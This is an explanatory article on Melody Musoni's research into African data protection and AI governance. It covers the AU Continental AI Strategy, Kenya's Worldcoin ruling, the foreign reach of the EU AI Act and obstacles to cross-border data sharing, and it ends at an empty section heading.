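# Melody Musoni on AI and data governance in Africa and cooperation with Europe

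## Who is Melody Musoni, and which laws and policies does she write about?

Melody Musoni is a lawyer and policy researcher who works on data protection, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital policy in Africa, and on African cooperation with the European Union (EU) in those fields. She argues that African countries should get their data protection laws and regulators working before they write laws specific to AI. She and her co-author Verengai Mabika also argue that Africa and Europe should draw up a common framework of AI rules.

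She made the first argument in 2023 in *Looking into the crystal ball*, a commentary for her employer, the think tank European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM). She reasoned that data protection laws already cover much of what AI systems do with people's information, including the processing of biometric data, profiling and automated processing. She made the second with Mabika in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, after a November 2025 summit between the EU and the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 African states. They found the summit's declaration weak and proposed that the two sides write a framework together. Her wider aim appears in a remark quoted in African Business' *Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025): "we want to be standard-makers, not standard-takers."

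### Career

Musoni holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in law from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, and a doctorate on cybercrime and cloud computing law. PrivCon Nigeria's short biography, *Melody Musoni*, gives the fullest account of her career and lists her master's degree as one in cyberlaw. She has about a decade of experience in legal practice and academia, where she specialised in privacy, cybersecurity and information technology law.

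Before joining ECDPM, Musoni was a senior data protection expert and adviser at the Secretariat of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). SADC is one of Africa's regional economic communities, the blocs through which neighbouring states coordinate policy. She assisted the Secretariat with its data protection and compliance programmes, according to *Melody Musoni*, a University of Oxford interview for a research series on Africa's digital partnerships. In the interview, she recommended that regional economic communities help their members pass data protection laws.

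Musoni's biographies give different job titles. ECDPM's staff profile, *Melody Musoni*, lists her as a policy analyst in the digital economy and governance team, while PrivCon Nigeria, the Oxford interviewers and the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) call her a policy officer. The staff profile is undated, but it is probably the better guide to her current title because ECDPM employs her.

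Outside ECDPM, she founded AIfrica Conversations, where Africans discuss how AI affects society, the economy and politics and how governments might regulate it. She has also advised a project on AI in African primary schools. Her research subjects include digital identity systems, gender and crime online, data localisation (rules that keep data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad) and digital sovereignty (a state's authority over the digital infrastructure, data and online activity that concern it). In 2024 her team built an interactive tool that maps data policies and data protection laws across Africa, and she presented it in ECDPM's *Mapping AI governance in Africa*.

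### ECDPM and its funders

ECDPM was founded in 1986 and has its headquarters in Maastricht, with a second office in Brussels. It describes itself as an independent "think and do tank". Its staff publish policy research, advise governments, run training and convene meetings between officials. It works mainly on relations between Africa and Europe. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it had 44 employees at the end of that year. It extended its digital work to AI in 2024, and in 2025 it published papers on AI in African health care, education and farming. The annual report lists Musoni and her colleague Chloe Teevan as the contacts for this work.

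ECDPM reported €8.59 million in funding for 2025, most of it from Europe. Nine European governments supplied €5.06 million, or 59%, including €2.99 million from the Dutch foreign ministry. Entries under the European Commission, the EU's executive, total roughly €1.05 million more, including €344,047 from its unit for digital transformation in partner countries. The Gates Foundation gave €624,601 and the Foundation to Promote Open Society gave €310,869. The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, contributed €187,226, about 2% of the total.

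Those figures matter when reading Musoni's work on Europe because several of the funders are parties to the cooperation she assesses. ECDPM says its funding leaves it free to set its own agenda, and most of the governments' money is general institutional support not tied to a specific project. Musoni also criticizes the funders in her writing. She and Mabika wrote that the EU "must stop being one-sided" in its dealings with Africa.

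Musoni's ECDPM commentaries and briefs carry a notice that the views are the author's own, so they don't represent the institution's position. Much of her work is co-written, and an argument that appears under her name may belong equally to someone else. She writes as "I" when she argues for putting data protection before AI laws, but she makes the case for a joint AU-EU framework with Mabika.

### The African instruments and the European ones

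Musoni's proposals are based on a few continental agreements. The oldest is the Malabo Convention, the African Union (AU) treaty on cybersecurity, electronic commerce and personal data. It took nine years to enter into force because it needed fifteen ratifications. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, Akana and King'ori contrast the convention with the AU Data Policy Framework of 2022, which offers governments guidance on managing data. The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) is meant to create a single African market, and its Digital Trade Protocol covers data transfers. The Continental AI Strategy is the AU's plan for developing and governing AI.

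| Instrument | Date | What it covers | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Adopted 2014; in force since 8 June 2023 | Personal data protection, electronic commerce, cybersecurity | Yes, those that have ratified it |
| AU Data Policy Framework | 2022 | National policies for personal and non-personal data | No |
| AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol | Adopted February 2024 | Digital trade between African countries, including data transfers | Yes, those that ratify it, once it is in force |
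| Continental AI Strategy | Adopted July 2024, for 2025 to 2030 | Development, use and governance of AI | No |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and in the Oxford interview Musoni described it as a means of extending EU authority over data processing beyond Europe's borders. The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by level of risk and reaches some providers outside the EU. Both laws come up in discussions of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules abroad through the pull of the EU market and imitation by other governments. In *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, Musoni (2024) wrote that the GDPR had influenced African data protection laws in this way and that the AI Act would probably do the same for AI. *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, a study of the AI Act and global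 standard-setting, allows that the EU can take rules from elsewhere as well as set them. The EU also finances infrastructure and related projects abroad through its Global Gateway programme.

### What the Continental AI Strategy contains

The AU took five years to produce its AI strategy. In 2019 its technical committee on communication and digital technology asked member states to form a working group on AI. The committee approved an outline in November 2023, and the AU Commission, the union's executive arm, held online consultations the following April. The AU's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra at its session of 18 and 19 July. Musoni, writing in January, had expected it to be endorsed at a summit in February.

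Its stated mission is to use AI to speed up social and economic change, to limit the harm AI could do to African people and countries, and to build the capabilities member states lack. The AU ties these aims to Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan. The executive summary lists five focus areas: benefits, capabilities, risks, investment and cooperation. The main text adds governance and regulation as a sixth, and Akana and King'ori treat governance as the foundation for the others.

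Fifteen action areas follow from these:

- **Use of AI:** adoption in government, in priority sectors, in private companies and in start-ups.
- **Capabilities:** datasets and computing, skills, research, and investment.
- **Safeguards:** governance and regulation, ethical principles, technical standards for safety and security, and information integrity and media literacy.
- **Cooperation:** coordination within Africa, participation in global AI governance, and partnerships with other regions.

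Agriculture, health and education are the top three sectors for adoption. The AU adds climate adaptation, citing an estimate that weather, climate and water hazards directly affected more than 110 million Africans in 2022.

The African Union's approach to regulation begins with laws that many countries already have, such as those on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property. It calls enacting and fully implementing these laws "a crucial first step to governing AI in Africa", a position close to the one Musoni had taken the year before. It then wants governments to look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig and platform workers, standards for the public purchase of AI systems, and the approval of AI as a medical device. The AU also wants new "risk-based regulations" at national and regional level, and it plans to develop model AI legislation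 that member states can adapt.

Several new institutions would support these rules. Each country would have an independent body to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give people redress. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups seeking to build novel, large-scale systems with significant effects on African societies. Public registers would list the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. The AU also recommends regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where developers test a product against existing rules before wider use.

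The AU Strategy's passages on data show why Musoni's two subjects, AI and data governance, are hard to separate. Developers cannot get most public and private data in Africa, and many organisations lack the infrastructure or procedures to share them. The continent had only 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023. In response, the AU asks for national policies on access to non-personal data, regional data pools, and a regional instrument on transferring data across borders for AI. That instrument should follow the Malabo Convention and the Data Policy Framework. The Strategy mentions the AfCFTA as a future market but omits its Digital Trade Protocol, which was adopted five months before the Strategy.

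Funding is the vaguest part of the programme, and the AU gives no total cost. The AU holds that AI development should depend primarily on African governments and companies, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". But it also seeks foreign funds and technical help, proposes a regional fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money, and plans two financing forums by 2030.

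The timetable has two phases with a gap for review:

- **2025 to 2026:** set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money, create the advisory board and choose centres of excellence.
- **2027:** review progress and refine the indicators.
- **From 2028:** carry out the core projects.

An African AI readiness index would track each country's progress. In May 2026, the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, gave the same 2025 to 2030 period and the same 2027 review.

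Member states carry the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for putting the plan into effect. The AU asks them to:

- develop national AI strategies and governance mechanisms;
- train AI specialists and keep them in Africa;
- declare AI a national priority and raise domestic money for it, partly through public-private partnerships;
- support start-ups and invest in young people's digital skills;
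- develop flexible regulation for the safety and security risks of advanced AI.

These are requests, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty. The AU promises to tailor its support to each country, because members differ widely in electricity, broadband, skills and data laws.

In 2024 the AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (2026) cites research by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that found fifteen published national strategies or policies by March 2026. The later count may use a broader definition, so the real increase could be smaller. Fifteen is still well under a third of the AU's 55 members, all of which are meant to have a national strategy or policy by the time the Strategy's first phase closes at the end of 2026.

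## Should African countries pass AI laws now?

In a 2023 ECDPM commentary, Musoni thought African countries should take time to learn about AI before regulating it. She wanted governments to use that time to make their data protection laws work.

### Data protection first

Musoni points out that many AI systems use personal data. Data protection laws already cover biometric data, profiling and automated processing, and they give people rights over their information. The Malabo Convention also covers automated processing. A country that enforces such rules therefore regulates a good part of AI without an AI law, but 18 African countries had no data protection law when she wrote.

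The laws do little without a regulator that companies take seriously. Musoni wanted data protection authorities with "teeth", and named Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner and South Africa's Information Regulator as examples. Such bodies need financial, institutional and political independence, because politicians and companies will otherwise put pressure on them. They also need the power to impose heavy penalties. If fines are small, she reasoned, a foreign company will see little risk in testing its product without complying. She also wanted regulators to join the Network of African Data Protection Authorities, which could draft model rules on technologies such as facial recognition for national governments to consider.

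Musoni would turn to AI-specific law only after that. She worried that early regulation might stifle innovation, so she proposed starting with regulatory sandboxes. Governments would learn from these supervised tests and from studies of AI's effects on African people, and could then write laws that reflect African values and international standards. In the meantime, she thought they should use the size of their markets to bargain, for example by requiring foreign AI companies to work with small local firms or invest in local innovation hubs.

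One weakness of the plan is that a sandbox needs officials who understand the system being tested, and many regulators have no such staff. In her January 2024 brief, Musoni suggested that regulators hire AI specialists and that several countries share them, since private companies pay more. The other weakness is that some AI harms have little to do with personal data. A model that gives farmers bad planting advice could ruin a harvest without breaking any data protection law.

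### How the Worldcoin case ended

Musoni's example was Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2023 it invited Kenyans to have their eyes scanned by a device called the Orb in exchange for tokens worth about $49. More than 350,000 people registered within a week of the launch, roughly a quarter of Worldcoin's customers worldwide, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The Kenyan authorities had suspended the project and were still investigating it when Musoni wrote.

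Civil society groups, including the Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, went to court that August. On 5 May 2025, in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2025), the judge ruled that the companies behind Worldcoin had broken the country's Data Protection Act and violated the constitutional right to privacy. She found that:

- they collected iris and facial scans before they had validly registered with the regulator;
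- they failed to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the study of risks to people that the Act requires;
- people's consent was neither free nor informed, because the companies paid for it in tokens and their agents often accepted the terms on users' behalf;
- they sent the data abroad without showing that it would have adequate protection there.

The judge barred further collection unless the companies complied with the law. She gave them seven days to destroy the scans under the regulator's supervision, but it took months. Kenyan officials travelled to Germany to oversee the deletion in November 2025, according to Nation's *Worldcoin*, which also reported that the project's Kenyan operations remained suspended. The Star's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin* reports that the regulator publicly confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026.

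The case supports Musoni's central claim, since the judge used a 2019 data protection law to stop a large biometric project and needed no AI law. It reflects less well on the regulator she had held up as an example. In June 2022 the regulator told the companies to restrict their processing, and they replied that they would carry on. The regulator found them in breach in September 2023, but it was the civil society groups that won the court order. None of the three orders was a fine, the penalty Musoni had relied on to deter foreign companies. The dispute was about how Worldcoin collected data, so it doesn't show whether the same law could deal with an AI system that makes bad decisions using lawfully obtained data.

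### What she wanted from the AU's strategy

In the January 2024 brief, Musoni set out what the Continental AI Strategy should contain, starting with data. Africans use AI systems built elsewhere with little African data, and these systems can reinforce racial and gender biases. She wanted the AU to explain how it would address both the missing data and the bias.

She also wanted principles drawn from African values such as ubuntu, the idea that a person is a person through others, which puts the community before the individual. She expected the AU to address human rights, including the use of AI in mass surveillance. The strategy would also need a way for the AU to help member states carry it out.

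The finished Strategy covers data and promises support to each country, but researchers disagree about how African its approach is. In *Strategy as Governance*, an introduction to a set of journal articles on African AI policy, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) find that much of the Strategy follows concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations. They call the drafting rushed and opaque, with most of the work done between April and July 2024. They also think the AU wrote the Strategy mainly for diplomatic use. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told ministers that it would be used for advocacy in negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital policy.

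Others are less critical. In the same set of articles, Nanjala Nyabola criticises superficial uses of ubuntu but thinks the AU's ethical demands point in the right direction. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) analysed 99 AU documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. He found that the AU consistently rejected imported ethics, but that most of the documents were broader digital policies or communiqués with no binding force. He thinks the AU uses ambitious plans to attract money and build institutions that don't yet exist, and so risks making plans that those institutions can't carry out. This risk makes Musoni's request for practical help to member states the most important item on her list.

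### Her forecasts for 2024 and after

Musoni also made forecasts in the brief. The African Union endorsed its strategy five months later than she expected, a small miss. Her forecast for national strategies was more accurate. She counted fewer than ten countries with an AI strategy or policy, expected more to follow, and named Kenya and Ethiopia among those to watch. Ethiopia adopted its policy in June 2024 and Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025. By March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment had counted fifteen countries.

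Her starting figure is open to dispute. Her examples included Morocco, Tunisia and Sierra Leone, none of which was on the AU's 2024 list of six countries. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) places Sierra Leone among about 34 countries with no AI policy or roadmap.

Shehu and Onunwa also scored twenty countries on what their governments did after publishing a strategy, using twelve criteria that included budgets, legal frameworks and monitoring. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with money, laws or a way to track progress. Kenya was an exception on money, with a commitment of about $1.1 billion by 2030. Regional bodies are now writing strategies as well. East African Community ministers had a draft before them in November 2026, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026).

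Data protection laws are just as hard to count. Musoni wrote in January 2024 that 15 countries still lacked one, which would leave 40 of the AU's 55 members with a law. That November, Okolo (2024), in *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa*, counted 38. Shehu and Onunwa gave 35 in October 2025, while the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI in Africa* (2025) put the number above 40. Countries are unlikely to have repealed their laws, so the researchers probably used different definitions.

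Musoni's clearest mistake was to think South Africa likely to "lead the pack" in developing a national AI strategy. Her reasons were that the country ranked second in sub-Saharan Africa on a 2023 index of government readiness for AI, and that the coming election might speed up the work. The cabinet did not approve a draft policy for public comment until 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. Journalists at News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals it cited did not exist. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure had damaged its credibility. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes the false references to AI.

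The replacement is also late. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that officials must put a new draft before the cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that. In November 2026 the officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new version. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that members of parliament are meanwhile considering a dedicated AI law. South Africa could therefore debate an AI law before it has finished its AI policy.

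Musoni also expected AI sandboxes to "mushroom" across the continent. This forecast is hard to check because surveys of African AI policy tend to count strategies and laws rather than sandboxes. Shehu and Onunwa describe a sandbox in Mauritius that attracted $100 million in investment and supported 30 AI start-ups, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a continental trend.

Musoni's forecast about European influence has held up best. She thought African governments might model AI laws on the EU AI Act, though she wasn't sure how much of the text they would borrow. Kenya and Ethiopia have since drafted AI bills, and both follow the EU's risk-based approach, as Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). The Ethiopian draft bans some kinds of AI system and sets criminal penalties.

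### How the EU AI Act reaches African companies

African companies may have to follow the EU AI Act whatever their own governments do. Musoni's brief described two ways this could happen, based on the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final law kept both. The Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to companies outside the EU when someone uses their system's output in the EU.

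Suppose a company in Nairobi calculates credit scores. If it sells its software to a bank in Portugal, the EU AI Act applies because the company has placed an AI system on the EU market. If it keeps the software in Nairobi and sends the bank only a score for each loan applicant, the Act still applies because the bank uses the output in the EU. If the company scores only Kenyans for Kenyan lenders, it has to follow Kenyan law but not the Act.

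The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. To serve the Portuguese bank, the company would have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and appoint a representative in the EU. It has some time to prepare, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already subject to EU safety law start on 2 August 2028.

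If Kenya passed an AI law with different risk categories and paperwork from the EU's, the company would have to assess and document the same software twice. If Kenya copied the EU's rules, one set of documents might be enough for both markets. This is why Musoni thought African AI companies and multinationals would probably lobby African governments for laws like the EU's.

Governments have borrowed from the EU, but there is less evidence that companies pushed them to do it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces how EU data protection rules spread and concludes that other governments copied them mostly because they found the European blueprint attractive. Something similar may be happening with AI. Yilma and Wodajo point out that the AU's own Strategy lists the EU AI Act among the good practices African governments should consider. A government that takes this advice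 will end up with a European-style law without any lobbying from companies. Many African companies have no European customers, so they have little to gain from EU-style paperwork.

Imitating foreign laws has drawbacks, whatever the reason for it. Critics cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) warn that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. Yilma and Mutung'u make the same point about laws written for well-funded regulators and for consumers who know their rights. Musoni had also wanted African countries to write laws that meet their own needs, and she asked foreign funders not to impose their approaches.

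She returned to foreign influence in a paper with Okolo and Abiero, which ECDPM published on 25 November 2026. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* maps personal data protection laws, national data strategies, and AI strategies or policies in every region of the continent. It then examines how outsiders shape them, including through the Brussels effect, the foreign reach of the GDPR and the AI Act, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the international summits on AI safety.

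The three authors find that progress is uneven and that governments still pay too little attention to how much AI governance and data governance depend on each other. They conclude that countries need to work on data infrastructure, institutional capacity, regional coordination and ethical accountability at the same time. This differs in emphasis from the sequence Musoni proposed on her own in 2023, but the two are compatible because a government can strengthen its data regulator while training AI specialists, without passing an AI law.

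### The case for binding AI rules

The main argument against waiting is that it leaves Africans with less protection than people elsewhere. Yilma and Wodajo observe that a strategy is only a plan and normally creates no legal duties or institutions. A person harmed by an AI system therefore cannot sue under one. Yilma and Wodajo argue that unless "robust governance arrangements" follow, African policymakers will be settling for less than their counterparts in other regions.

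This objection is stronger against the AU's approach than against Musoni's, since she wants governments to enforce binding data protection laws while they wait. She and the critics disagree about the harms those laws miss and how long to tolerate the gap. Yilma and Mutung'u have no doubt that Africa needs AI legislation to deal with risks to individual rights, social cohesion and national security, but they share her worry about enforcement. Many countries have passed data protection laws without setting up or adequately funding the body that should enforce them, and AI laws could easily go unenforced for the same reasons.

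New laws can also help fix the problem by creating regulators. Kenya's bill would establish an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a policy brief that examines the damage weak institutions do in Kenya and Ethiopia, recommends national bodies to oversee AI because people experience its harms locally. Still, a new regulator may lack independence, a problem Musoni warned about in data protection. Ethiopia's draft law sets out the regulatory powers of the country's AI Institute. The institute already has a mandate to develop and sell AI products as well as to regulate private AI research, so it could end up regulating its own competitors.

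Musoni's writing partly answers her critics. She never opposed AI laws in principle, and by January 2024 she was urging governments to consider legal frameworks that hold everyone involved in an AI system, including foreign companies, accountable throughout the system's life. She also called the EU AI Act a useful reference point for national AI laws. She would probably agree that Africa needs binding rules, but add that they will fail without capable regulators and a good fit with local conditions. *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024), a later paper, likewise found that national circumstances lead governments to depart from the AU's plans.

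Neither the 2023 commentary nor the 2024 brief gives a test for when a country has waited long enough. Kenya's case shows why such a test is needed. Musoni cited its regulator as an example of one with real power, and the Worldcoin ruling showed that its courts will enforce the data protection law against a foreign company. By her reasoning, Kenya may now be ready for an AI law, while a country with no data protection law still has other work to do first.

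## Why does data not move freely between African countries?

Even an African country with a good data protection law and a capable regulator can lack the data its AI developers need, because much of that data is held in other countries. In *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (October 2024), Musoni and her ECDPM colleagues Poorva Karkare and Chloe Teevan found that African governments agree in AU documents to share data across borders, but put national interests first at home.

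AI is one of their main reasons for wanting more data sharing, since a developer may not find enough data in one country to train a model for a particular sector. For example, a start-up in Malawi might be building an app that recognises maize diseases from photographs. Pictures from Zambia and Mozambique would give it more examples of rare diseases and make the app more likely to work in all three countries. The original owners would lose nothing, because data doesn't run out when other people use it. The authors expect pooled data to help in this way but don't test the idea. They also acknowledge that many governments' records are outdated or unreliable, and combining poor records from several countries would not improve them.

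The research included an analysis of African policies, interviews with more than 60 officials, experts and company representatives, and case studies of three contrasting countries. Senegal was among the first to adopt a data strategy inspired by the AU Data Policy Framework. Nigeria has a lively digital economy but was slow to write a data strategy, and Mozambique is one of the continent's least digitally prepared countries.

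This design works well for finding out why officials hold data back, but it can't show how common each reason is among the AU's 55 members or how much data each one stops. The authors did not measure data flows or include a case study of a country that shares data well with its neighbours. Such a case study would have helped show which obstacles matter most. The European Commission funded the research, and the EU also pays for some of the African data policy work the authors discuss, but they do report interviewees' complaints about European influence.

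### Digital sovereignty and data localisation

Some governments keep data at home because they think digital sovereignty requires it. Musoni disagrees, and in the Oxford interview she defines digital sovereignty as covering a state's control over its data wherever that data is hosted. Localisation is only one way to seek that control, and it can fail.

In 2013 Microsoft challenged a US government demand for data on a server in Ireland. The US Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever they store it. So even if an African government makes an American cloud company keep data in a local data centre, the United States can still demand it.

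Musoni discusses the case in her own chapter of a longer comparison by Musoni, Karkare and colleagues (2023), *Global approaches to digital sovereignty*. The chapter and the interview describe these approaches:

| Place | How governments seek control | Rules on sending data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal power over US companies, which dominate the world market | Few restrictions; opposes localisation |
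| China | State access to data that originates in China | Strict local storage rules and security reviews |
| EU | Individual rights under the GDPR, which reaches beyond Europe | Allows transfers with safeguards |
| Africa | Varies by country; many governments want local data centres | Ghana has no local storage requirement, while Zambia's rules are strict |

The AU's 2020 Digital Transformation Strategy called for keeping data in African data centres, but its 2022 Data Policy Framework warned against strict local storage rules. Musoni expected governments that followed the framework to keep their data centres but become more open to sharing data.

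There are good reasons to keep some data nearby. Foreign companies run much of Africa's cloud computing, and African leaders fear that they will profit from African data while local firms get little. In *Africa's Digital Edge*, a brief for the EU's security studies institute, Bômont and Marangio (2026) call local storage and processing crucial to Africa's digital sovereignty but warn that overly strict localisation could split African markets. They report that Ghana, Zambia and Zimbabwe turned down health deals with the United States over data concerns. Those refusals fit Musoni's definition well, since the governments exercised control by rejecting a contract rather than by choosing where to put a server.

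### Nigeria's list of approved countries

Nigeria used to rely heavily on localisation. In 2011 its central bank required companies to process domestic card payments through a local switch, and guidelines from 2013 told technology companies to host customer data in the country. Musoni and colleagues cite experts who thought these rules made little economic sense, because weak infrastructure and cybersecurity raised the cost of local storage. Nigeria's policy has since become more open. Its 2023 Data Protection Act lets companies send personal data abroad if the recipient is required to protect it adequately.

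Nigeria also had a "whitelist" of countries it considered safe destinations for personal data. The list included countries that had ratified the Malabo Convention, and others such as the United States, which has no federal data protection law. The authors think economic and political interests shaped the choice. The Ikigai Innovation Institute sued the government's technology agency over the list, and the High Court struck the list down because some of the countries did not protect personal data adequately. Mozambique, Comoros and Guinea-Bissau, for example, had no data protection law or authority.

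Comoros, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique all signed the convention, but their obligations differ. According to the African Union (2024) list of signatures and ratifications, Comoros and Guinea-Bissau had only signed, which did not bind them to pass a law. Mozambique ratified the convention in 2019 but was still drafting its law five years later, so even ratification is poor evidence that a country will keep personal data safe.

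Companies can still send data out of Nigeria after the ruling by using contracts, codes of conduct or the consent of the people concerned. But each company then has to arrange the protection itself, which is harder for a small firm than checking a list. The case also strengthens Musoni's argument for putting data protection first, because Nigeria cannot safely open its borders to data until its neighbours have working laws.

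Botswana also has a whitelist, which includes South Africa and Kenya but not Mozambique. Neither South Africa nor Kenya had ratified the convention by July 2024, but both are trade partners of Botswana.

### Senegal, Mozambique and rival agencies

Senegal shows that a government can work with China and Europe at once. In 2021 it opened a national data centre with Chinese finance and Huawei equipment. Some analysts took this as a sign that Senegal was attracted to China's model, which keeps all servers inside the country. President Macky Sall pushed for public data to move to the centre, but progress was limited and many organisations kept using private data centres. Senegal then wrote its 2023 data strategy with help from the EU and the German development agency GIZ. The strategy emphasises privacy and security, so the Huawei equipment evidently did not commit Senegal to Chinese rules.

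In Senegal, the data protection authority is part of the obstacle. It applies the law so strictly that organisations need its permission to share even non-personal data. This complicates the case for stronger regulators, which Musoni supports, because a strict regulator can delay the sharing of weather or crop data that may pose no risk to anyone's privacy.

In Mozambique the government has struggled to fill its national data centre, which was running at about half its capacity at the time of the research. It has tried a decree and persuasion to get public bodies to store their data there. The national biotechnology centre keeps its data in Mozambique whatever the cost, to protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The government's main concern is cybersecurity, and it has since adopted two more legal texts on it, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Mozambique Tightens Cyber Regulations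 With New Legal Measures*.

The authors found other obstacles inside governments:

- **Overlapping powers:** Nigeria's 2023 Act did not repeal an earlier regulation that a different agency oversees. Mozambique's telecommunications and information technology regulators are unsure who does what.
- **Fees:** Nigeria's identity agency and Senegal's statistics agency charge for access to data because the central government gives them too little money.
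- **Secrecy:** ministries distrust one another, and a request for another ministry's data can take a long time to pass up and down the hierarchy.
- **Old data:** Nigeria still bases its statistics on a 2006 census.

Some data does cross borders. Central bank rules govern sharing between banks, and international agreements cover weather data. In East Africa, governments exchange forest data through a regional observatory. These arrangements have done better than general promises to share, perhaps because they serve a specific purpose among people who already need one another's data.

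### European influence on African data laws

Many African countries modelled their data protection laws on the GDPR. Musoni and colleagues cite research attributing recent laws in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania to pressure from Europe rather than to the Malabo Convention. They add that companies already following the GDPR lobbied African governments for similar laws, but they don't name the companies. Some rules also reflect colonial history, with Mozambique's banking rules following Portuguese practice and Senegal's regulations resembling the French system.

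The authors worry that European-style laws can make sharing data within Africa harder. A country that has met the EU's standards may hesitate to send data to a neighbour that hasn't. Such a country also has a commercial reason to prioritise Europe, since most African countries exchange more data and goods with partners outside the continent than with one another.

This problem comes more from uneven adoption than from the GDPR itself. If all the countries in a region had similar laws, companies could move data between them more easily, whoever wrote the original text. West Africa is fairly close to this point. In a 2024 count, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau and Liberia were the only members of the regional bloc ECOWAS without a data protection law. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that Liberia's president has since signed one.

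ECOWAS has had a binding data protection act since 2010, and Guinea, Mali, Niger and Togo reportedly copied parts of it into their own laws. The act predates the Malabo Convention, so the claim that the convention inspired it can't be right. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) dates the convention's first draft to 2011, and the AU did not adopt the convention until 2014. ECOWAS is now updating its act, and its *Revision of the Supplementary Act* (2024) lists cross-border transfers among the subjects to cover.

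### The Malabo Convention's record

The Malabo Convention was supposed to give Africa common rules. It took nine years to come into force, and did so only when Mauritania ratified it in 2023, as Diallo recounts in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*. By July 2024, sixteen countries had ratified it. Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Algeria and Morocco had done neither.

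Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) put the number of ratifications of the Malabo Convention at sixteen in October 2025. *The Malabo Convention*, a campaign page by Youth Democracy Cohort, gives twenty for 2026. Both figures are well under half of the AU's members.

One reason is that the convention covers both data protection and cybersecurity, on which African countries have usually passed separate laws. A government that dislikes one part has to reject or delay the whole convention.

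The AU convention's slow progress also made it less useful. Musoni and colleagues write that at least 34 countries had data protection laws before the AU adopted it in 2014, but they probably meant before it entered into force in 2023. Musoni's own 2023 count implies that about 37 countries had a law by then. If 34 already had one in 2014, only three more passed one in the next nine years, yet Musoni and colleagues describe five East and Central African laws as recent. Their argument still makes sense with the later date, because most countries had their own rules by the time the convention took effect and so had less reason to join.

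Kenya's cabinet, for example, approved the convention in 2025, but parliament had not ratified it by September 2026. *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reports on a policy brief that partly attributes the delay to a belief that Kenyan law is already better. According to the brief, Kenya could propose amendments to the convention after joining, so the revision that Musoni and her co-authors mentioned in 2024 seems not to have got far.

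The convention requires adequate protection when personal data leaves the AU, but it gives countries that do join little guidance on localisation or on how to transfer data. A company in Ghana that wants to send customer records to Rwanda will get little help from it, although both countries have ratified it.

The AU also can't punish governments that break their promises, and it has no power over states that have not ratified an agreement. The authors think this encourages leaders to make declarations and neglect the work that should follow.

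Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu goes further in allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026). He points to a 2025 Interpol operation in which police from 18 African countries and Britain made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. He thinks it succeeded because the police had shared aims and established channels, though he accepts that investigators still need legal powers. The comparison with ordinary data sharing is imperfect, because police forces chasing the same criminals have a much stronger motive to cooperate than two statistics offices do.

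### How countries apply the AU Data Policy Framework

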